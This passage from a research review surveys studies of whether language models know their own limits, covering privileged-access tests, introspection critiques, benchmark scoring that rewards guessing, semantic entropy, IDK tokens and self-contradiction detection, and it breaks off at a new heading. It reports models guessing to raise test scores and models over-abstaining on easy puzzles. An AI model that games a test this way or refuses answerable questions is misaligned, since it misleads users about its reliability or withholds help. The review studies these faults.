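A prompt can also encourage a model to abstain by offering that option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, on 1,000 logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, given some premises. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time.

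Labelling the extra option "Triangular" or "Cerulean" worked almost as well as labelling it "Unknown", and in one reply a model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, whereas guessing would give 50%. Ling and colleagues conclude that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention.

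Their figures are also consistent with real uncertainty. A model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 66%. The models had scored 79% on all the puzzles together, so they were abstaining more often on puzzles they found hard. In puzzles of this kind, "Unknown" means that the premises don't settle the matter, but a model may choose it simply because it failed to find a proof. This would explain why, when asked, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the puzzle rather than to their own ability.

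The effect also has limits. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference. The models chose "Unknown" far more often on puzzles where it was the right answer than on other puzzles, and larger versions of Gemma overused it less. But models sometimes abstained more than 20% of the time even on puzzles that needed only one to three steps, so difficulty can't fully explain why they abstained.

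### The test of privileged access

Researchers distinguish self-knowledge from the use of cues with an idea from philosophy called *privileged access*, a way of knowing your own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without observing your own behaviour. The usual test for a language model is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. Both models can learn from the record and from cues in the text, but only the first could also draw on its own internal state.

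Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of the replies they would give to imagined prompts, such as the second character of their completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If a model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers asked about a property because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the imagined setting and just complete the sentence. The models had to make their predictions without first writing out any reasoning.

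Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same behaviour, and tested them all on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. A lack of training data doesn't explain Llama's advantage either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

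A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new training in predicting itself. Its predictions nonetheless matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%. A model that had merely memorised facts about itself should have kept describing its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may work out part of the reply internally and use it to predict the property they are asked about. This would explain why they failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge,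 predicting whether an answer will be true is a different task, because truth depends on the world as well as on the model.

### Predicting correctness and other behaviour

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to correctness by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from exam questions alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Neither model predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting its own correctness, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's. These similar scores are weak evidence against privileged access because Llama answers 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do just as well.

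When the predictors in Xiao and colleagues' study could also see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on the records of eight models. It judged the answers of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own P(True), although only the Qwen model was trained for the task. For a developer who just wants to catch mistakes, a second model trained on a good record may be more useful than asking the first model about itself.

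Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a different control: they changed whom the question was about. They showed 12 models the exact questions from a set of behavioural tests and asked how often each would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The models' predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the same models answered about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no more knowledge of how they differed from other models than older and smaller ones did.

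On the test of ability in different subjects, asking models about themselves was again hardly better than asking about AI in general (0.43 against 0.40). But self-knowledge could add little here, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a particular model. The result for behaviour such as breaking a company's policies is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because models differ much more in how they behave.

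Other versions of the test have given conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters learned to predict how their behaviour would change in altered situations, but neither predicted its own changes better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that gave the same answers, even when those models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have privileged access on some tasks, but success on one task does not reliably predict success on another.

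### A second look at claims of introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined three of the experiments in which models seem to report on their own activations. They count a report as introspection only if it depends on something that nobody could recover from the input alone and comes from a representation *about* the model's own processing. The second condition is stricter. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers were unusually large might often be right without representing those numbers as part of the model's processing.

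The first experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues, used short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. A probe on Llama's activations sorted the descriptions into two groups, and Llama learned from examples in its prompt to predict the group of a new description. The groups largely matched the difference between ethical and unethical actions, which is visible in the text, so Llama's apparent knowledge of its own activations could have come from reading the descriptions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that its groups no longer followed the descriptions' meaning. Llama's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have got by always naming the larger group.

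Ji-An and colleagues had also formed groups without ethical labels, using the main pattern of variation in the activations. For these groups, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the model's layers process it. The classifier did as well as Llama or better, so the task didn't require access to later activations.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, such as a prompt containing the claim that the capital of France is Rome. Models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations would favour each answer. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", or the equivalent pair, matched or beat them. Its predictions for the true answer, for example, were right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. Singh and colleagues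 suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are.

The third experiment was concept injection, in which researchers steer a model's activations towards a concept and ask the model whether it detects the change. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Gemma reported an injection in 11% of the trials with a real injection, 49% of the new trials and none of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer, the models seemed to detect that something was odd, but none could reliably tell whether it came from the prompt or an injection.

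A narrower set of results remains. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models had privileged access, but point out that a model can work out its reply and read off a property of it without representing its own processing. They regard an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the best-controlled positive result. In that experiment, GPT-4o learned from examples to make choices using randomly chosen preferences that nobody had described to it. Its later reports of those preferences correlated at 0.54 with the ones it actually used, though it might have been recalling stored facts about itself.

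Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. Their shuffled labels are a harsh test, because a model might fail to report an arbitrary pattern in its activations but still be able to report a useful one, such as a signal that it doesn't know the answer. Their second condition is stricter than reliability requires. Even a simple rule that responded to an internal signal would be useful if it flagged answers likely to be wrong.

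### When a cue is good evidence

Defenders of self-knowledge can accept most of these findings and still argue that using cues is often sensible. If a model has never come across a name, it probably can't answer questions about the person, so unfamiliarity is good evidence of ignorance. People use cues too. Seo and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat, who argued that people judge whether they know something partly by how much comes to mind and how easily.

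How easily an answer comes to mind depends on who is trying to remember it, while the subject and form of a question are the same for everyone. A model that relied on signs of how easily it recalled an answer would be using cues and also showing self-knowledge. A model that relied only on the question would make predictable mistakes, such as being too confident about a minor detail in a celebrity's life.

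Some evidence suggests that models do more than judge how hard a question is. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.876, and was still related to correctness after a statistical adjustment for difficulty. However, the adjustment could only account for the kinds of difficulty that the researchers measured. The prompt also affected confidence, which fell by about three points after one change of format.

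### The same words with different knowledge

The two views make different predictions when the wording of a question stays the same but the model's knowledge changes.

| Test | If doubt depends on the text | If doubt depends on the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Two models get the same question, and only one knows the answer | Both are equally doubtful | The one that doesn't know is more doubtful |
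| A model gets the same question before and after it learns the answer | Its doubt stays the same | Its doubt falls |
| A model gets a reworded question that it can answer equally well | Its doubt may change | Its doubt stays the same |

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of the first test by comparing two models trained on different texts, and found that each model's own knowledge made a slight difference. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues ran a more systematic version in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on a model's activations before it answered to predict whether it would be right. They then tried to predict whether that same model would be right from the other models' activations as they read the same question.

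Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 75% to 80% of questions, so signs that one model knew the answer also helped to predict whether the others would be right. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions of this kind, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine comparisons. On mathematics they gave no advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a particular model remembers.

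The advantage on factual questions was small. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, Gemma's own activations led by an average of 0.034 on one set of trivia questions. Their figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for Gemma and 0.50 for the best of the other models, both close to chance. The choice of questions also puts the other models at a disadvantage, because any sign in their activations that they know the answer now leads to the wrong prediction. But this can happen only if their activations reflect what each model itself knows, which cues in the question can't explain.

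*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examined models' stated confidence, not their activations. On factual questions, it found nothing in that confidence specific to individual models, which largely agreed about which questions were hard. Both findings can be true if activations carry a weak signal about what a model knows and its stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks. Activations would then contain a little more information about a model's limits than its stated confidence does, as the first view holds, but much less than models' high scores on ordinary tests suggest.

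## Two proposals for making it dependable: better incentives or separate machinery

Even a weak signal of ignorance would be useful if models always acted on it, but researchers disagree about how to achieve this. Some think models guess because tests and training reward guessing, so developers should change the rewards. Others think nobody should rely on a model to check itself, and that a separate component should do it instead.

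### Why text prediction produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for changing how models are rewarded. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. The team published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

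They start with base models. It might seem that a model trained only to imitate true text would write only true statements, but they prove that this is not so. Their proof compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that

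$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and err_sort is the probability that it missorts a statement from the pile. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and falsehoods, and "I don't know" counts as valid. $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and ordinary text-prediction training tends to keep it small.

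The factor of two arises because falsehoods fill half of the pile in equal shares, so each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it must write that falsehood with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that share. The model may also wrongly reject valid statements. But if $\delta$ is small, it must give the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. Each valid one can have at most $1/|E|$, so together they can account for little of this total, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

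For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their date of birth, so a model that never saw the date can't tell true claims about it from false ones. A well-calibrated base model will therefore write false birthdays even if every date in its training text was right.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this should happen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

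The exact bound subtracts $\delta$ and two further corrections. For birthdays, the first correction is only 2/364. The second is $(35 + 6 \ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and about half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for very large training sets.

The theorem also assumes that facts are arbitrary, with no pattern that would help a model to work them out. It fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those appear many times in any large body of text. It doesn't explain why models invent books and articles, since other texts usually mention real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The meaning of "fact" has also changed since Kalai and Vempala first proposed the argument in 2024.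 *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact was then anything that belonged to the source of the training documents, true or not. The later proof starts from a set of errors instead.

Hallucination is still not inevitable for finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies that it would have a large $\delta$, but that is not a defect in an assistant. Because $\delta$ concerns how likely a model is to write each statement, a model could stop guessing and still state confidence figures that match how often it is right.

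### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance instead of inventing a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues think it falls short because developers judge models by tests scored like school exams. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Since a guess might be right, a model that always guesses will on average outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

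To see how common such marking is, they examined ten benchmarks (standard tests) from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, the software repairs in SWE-bench, and the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, the suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would score perfectly on that measure. Some tests do reward doubt, and Kalai and colleagues mention one with many questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer. They complain that such tests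 rarely appear on the leaderboards that get the most attention.

Accuracy alone can mislead. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer 63.2%. The older model was more accurate, but it made nearly four times as many errors.

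When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess every time, it attempted roughly another 62% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points, to 21.8%. If it did as well as before on the questions it had already been answering, about 9% of its extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. But more than half of the answers it had chosen to give were wrong, so it had also been guessing too often.

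The exam argument shows how a test-taker can get the highest score, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from the pressure to score well. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, one of its four authors, called the work "entirely theoretical". The link to real models is plausible, since developers use test scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release. A direct test would be to train similar models under different marking schemes and compare how often they guess.

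### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues propose a simple change to existing tests. The examiner picks a confidence threshold $t$ and states the marking scheme in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

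Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The $pt$ terms cancel, leaving $p > t$. The best policy is therefore to answer whenever confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 70% chance of being right then scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2. With that penalty the same guess would score +0.1 and be worth making.)

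| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a 70% guess | Average score for a 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty, and that developers should build it into the leading benchmarks instead of creating another specialised test. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust how often it abstains to suit the confidence threshold the penalty implies. If it isn't, a model that abstains often will do best under one threshold and a model that rarely abstains under another. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment *behavioural calibration*. An examiner can test for it without asking the model for a confidence figure, by checking whether the model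 abstains more and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

The *Nature* version includes an experiment on whether such marking would encourage developers to adopt a remedy for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This check reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also gained.

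However, penalising errors was enough to make the check worth adding for the developer, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. With a hidden penalty of one point, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, and again all four models gained. Stating the penalty also let the models adjust to it without the check, although at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four would have scored higher by never answering.

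The rule also can't give a model information it lacks, so a model that is equally confident in every answer still couldn't pick out its mistakes. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people seldom tell an assistant how sure it must be before answering. A model might therefore learn to respect thresholds in exams but keep guessing in conversation.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

The check in that experiment is a simple version of the rival proposal, which uses a system around the model to decide which answers to trust. The best-known such method is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They think models "just don't know they know what they don't know", meaning that models have more information about their ignorance than their answers reveal.

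They aim to catch wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the model would give a different answer if it tried again. Asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, for instance, a model may name the right variant on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
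2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both do, they belong together, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Work out the probability of each group and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The probability of a group can come from the model's token probabilities or simply from the share of answers in the group. The second option needs no access to the model's internals, and worked about as well. If $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$, the semantic entropy is

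$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of what the capital of Australia is. Five mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and two mean Melbourne. The entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

Entropy is measured here in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give about 2.30 nats. If all ten meant Canberra, they would form a single group with a probability of 1, and the entropy would be zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. But ten answers that all meant Sydney would also give zero. The method measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

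Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. The next best method was P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, at 0.698. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, because it treated different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. A classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687, and did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

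This was a clear improvement, but Yona and colleagues calculated that a model scoring in the range that includes 0.79 would still have to withhold many right answers to remove most of its errors. Grouping can also go wrong. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model sometimes gave a year and sometimes the full date. The method put these answers in separate groups and so overestimated the model's uncertainty.

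### Errors that agreement can't catch

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training text. *HACK* (2025) confirms that these occur, reporting hallucinations that Mistral models made with low semantic entropy. Halving the sampling temperature increased their number. A lower temperature makes any model repeat its most likely answer more often, so whether an error counts as confident depends partly on the sampling settings.

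Many errors do leave detectable signs, though. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the moment they committed to an answer. In 16% to 47% of their hallucinations, depending on the model, the right answer still had a probability of at least 20%. If each new attempt had a 20% chance of producing the right answer, ten attempts would include it about 89% of the time, and a check for agreement would probably detect the inconsistency. In the remaining hallucinations, the check would have to rely on the model giving different wrong answers.

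Honest refusals cause a different problem. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" may say it with very low entropy, so the measure gives refusals and confident facts the same score. A system can avoid this by recognising refusals from their wording. But if better incentives led models to decline whenever their answers would vary, the remaining errors would mostly be consistent ones, which semantic entropy misses.

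Semantic entropy is therefore only partly independent of the model. An outside program groups the model's answers and calculates the entropy, but those answers are its only evidence. To detect a misconception the model consistently repeats, the program would have to check the answers against an outside source, such as a search engine.

### Predicting disagreement from one answer

Sampling ten answers also takes up to ten times as much compute as giving one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a version that needs less compute in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They first measured the semantic entropy of a model's answers to many questions and labelled each question high or low. Then they trained a simple linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations during a single answer. The training didn't require knowing which answers were right.

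The probes predicted the labels with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well from the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could use such a probe to decide whether to refuse a question or run a search without first generating an answer.

Kossen and colleagues then compared how well the entropy probes and probes trained directly on correctness predicted errors. The two did about equally well on the kinds of question used in training. On other kinds, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model, but still did worse than sampling ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Probes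 trained on correctness may also rely on recognising the subject, as Seo and colleagues found.

Cues in the question can help the entropy probes too. One dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers, so recognising them was enough to predict low entropy well. In a better test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training had included no such passages. The probe may have been responding to the added text rather than to what the model could now answer, but a probe that looked only at the question would have missed the change.

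### A token for not knowing

Another option is to add a token for uncertainty to the model's vocabulary. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added IDK, which a model could write in place of an answer. They taught models to use it by continuing the text-prediction stage of training, with no labelled questions. A program can detect this token without interpreting phrases such as "I'm not certain".

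Normally, this training pushes all the probability towards the correct next token. Cohen and colleagues moved part of the target to IDK whenever the model's favourite token was wrong. The part they moved was

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's probability for the correct token and $p_{\text{max}}$ its probability for its favourite. Suppose a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 30%. Then $\lambda$ is ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the training target becomes 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If the favourite is right, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the model from giving IDK any probability.

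The factor of one half ensures that IDK never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token. A model can still learn to give IDK the highest probability, because over many facts that the model doesn't know, the correct token keeps changing while IDK stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens in this way and tested it on two sets of factual questions, rewritten as sentences to complete:

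| Method | TriviaQA: right, of answers given | TriviaQA: right, of all questions | PopQA: right, of answers given | PopQA: right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on the first token's probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| P(True) | 58.8% | 47.5% | 40.3% | 29.0% |
| Agreement between samples | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
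| IDK token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the token cut errors from 48% to 27.5% of the answers given, without losing any right answers overall. On PopQA, the same model's answers became far more reliable, but it answered only about a quarter of the questions and lost 42% of the right answers it had previously given. The comparison with agreement between samples is rough, because Cohen and colleagues accepted an answer if more than half the samples agreed with it and didn't calculate entropy. The token's advantage is that the model needs to generate only one answer. It worked poorly in the two smallest models they tried (70 and 160 million parameters), which lost most of their right answers.

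The token makes doubt easy to detect, but the network that writes it is the same one that might be wrong. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) combine a written warning with an outside check in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning reached a doubtful point. A small, separate probe then uses the model's activations to determine whether to run a search.

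### Uncertainty that describes and uncertainty that regulates

In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) makes an argument from physics that might seem to show that the separate component is unavoidable. The paper calls uncertainty *descriptive* if it carries information about a system's errors, and *regulatory* if it affects how the system's state changes or how much energy the system uses. It argues that current language models have at most the descriptive kind while they are in use.

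A model's weights, or parameters, stay fixed while people use it, so its uncertainty can't affect them. Each pass through the network also takes the same number of operations for a text of a given length, whether the result is right or wrong. A model's uncertainty could therefore perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones and still not be regulatory.

Gamal Eldin also measured entropy in three Llama models, on 18 physics problems in three groups of six. This entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole reply, and is different from semantic entropy. The first group needed only textbook results, such as the period of a planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth. The second changed the laws of physics, for example by making gravity weaken faster with distance, and the third changed them more drastically.

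| Model | Textbook: accuracy, entropy | Altered laws: accuracy, entropy | Extreme changes: accuracy, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67%, 0.339 | 17%, 0.361 | 17%, 0.357 |
| 8 billion parameters | 67%, 0.360 | 0%, 0.354 | 17%, 0.332 |
| 70 billion parameters | 100%, 0.091 | 67%, 0.103 | 17%, 0.102 |

Accuracy varied greatly between the groups, but average entropy barely changed. With six problems in each group, the largest model was the only one for which Gamal Eldin could show that average entropy was practically equal across groups. In a larger test, GPT-4o-mini answered 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three difficulty levels. Accuracy fell from 95.0% on the easiest problems to 61.8% on the hardest, while average entropy rose only from 0.172 to 0.186 nats.

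These averages don't show whether entropy can identify individual mistakes. Two groups of problems can have the same average entropy even if every wrong answer has higher entropy than every right one. For example, four easy problems with three right answers at 0.1 nats and one wrong answer at 0.5 average 0.2 nats, as do four hard problems with one right answer at 0.05 and three wrong answers at 0.25. An earlier version of the paper claimed that entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Gamal Eldin withdrew that claim in the November 2026 revision, which cites the work on semantic entropy as evidence that entropy can predict errors. Averaging over whole replies may also hide a signal found only in the few tokens that state the answer.

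The proof's conclusion depends almost entirely on its definition of regulation. A model with fixed weights that declined every question it would have got wrong, and answered all the others, would still count as having no regulatory uncertainty. Gamal Eldin accepts that a measure based on weights gives zero for every fixed-weight model, however well calibrated. If the measure included what a model does within a conversation, the result need not be zero. The definition of a system's state also includes any lasting memory, but the proof covers only the weights. An agent that saved a note about a doubtful answer and consulted it later would have changed its state because of its uncertainty.

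The claim about energy also depends on the definition. Each pass through the network uses a fixed amount of energy, but a whole reply does not, so a model that reasons for longer when it is unsure uses more. Gamal Eldin calls this the strongest objection and regards such behaviour as a weak analogue of regulation, but did not measure how much energy replies used.

Nelson and Narens define control more broadly, so that a model that asked for a missing detail instead of guessing would be controlling its behaviour even though its weights stayed the same. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. As Gamal Eldin recognises, errors do change the weights during training. Training could make a model abstain whenever its activations indicate ignorance, and the model could keep doing so after its weights are fixed.

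## Whether models notice errors and contradictions in their own text

A model can avoid writing a false statement by abstaining, but once it has written one, it has to notice the error to correct it. Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of a researcher, William Freeman, that gives his year of birth as 1955 in one place and 1960 in another. To correct the biography, the model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the sentences that conflict, decide which are false, and repair the text. It can tell by logic alone that the two years conflict, but it needs knowledge to decide which sentences are false. Both are, because Freeman was born in 1957.

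Detecting, locating and correcting errors are separate tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured all three. The version of Claude it tested detected only 10% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 detected 82%. Yet both models corrected a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek, which was more accurate to begin with. A model can apparently correct an error it has not detected, perhaps just by working through the problem again.

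### Contradictions between two versions of a sentence

The Freeman example comes from early research on contradictions. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. They then looked for contradictions in three steps:

1. They took a sentence from the description, such as one giving Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955. They showed the model only the text before that sentence and asked it to write a new sentence about when he was born. ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960.
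2. They showed a model both sentences and asked it to explain whether they contradicted each other, then to conclude with yes or no.
3. If the answer was yes, they asked the model to remove the conflicting information. The result was "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

This procedure produced contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and 22.9% of those from Vicuna, the weakest of the four models. ChatGPT found 83.2% of the contradictions in its own output, and 84.2% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. Vicuna found only 25.1% of the same contradictions.

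However, a reader of the original description would have seen only one of the two birth dates. The contradictions were between two attempts at the same sentence, so the method is closer to semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, than to proofreading. Mündler and colleagues also made the task much easier by placing the two sentences side by side and asking the model about them. In a long document, the model would have to find the pair itself. *LegalWiz* (2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 had trouble with subtle inconsistencies in long documents and trained human annotators also missed many.

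The third step deletes the disputed detail without deciding which sentence is false. This was sensible, because both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. It also means that the high scores measure whether a model can detect logical conflicts, and are little evidence of whether it can recognise a falsehood that conflicts with nothing nearby.

### Recognising a single false statement

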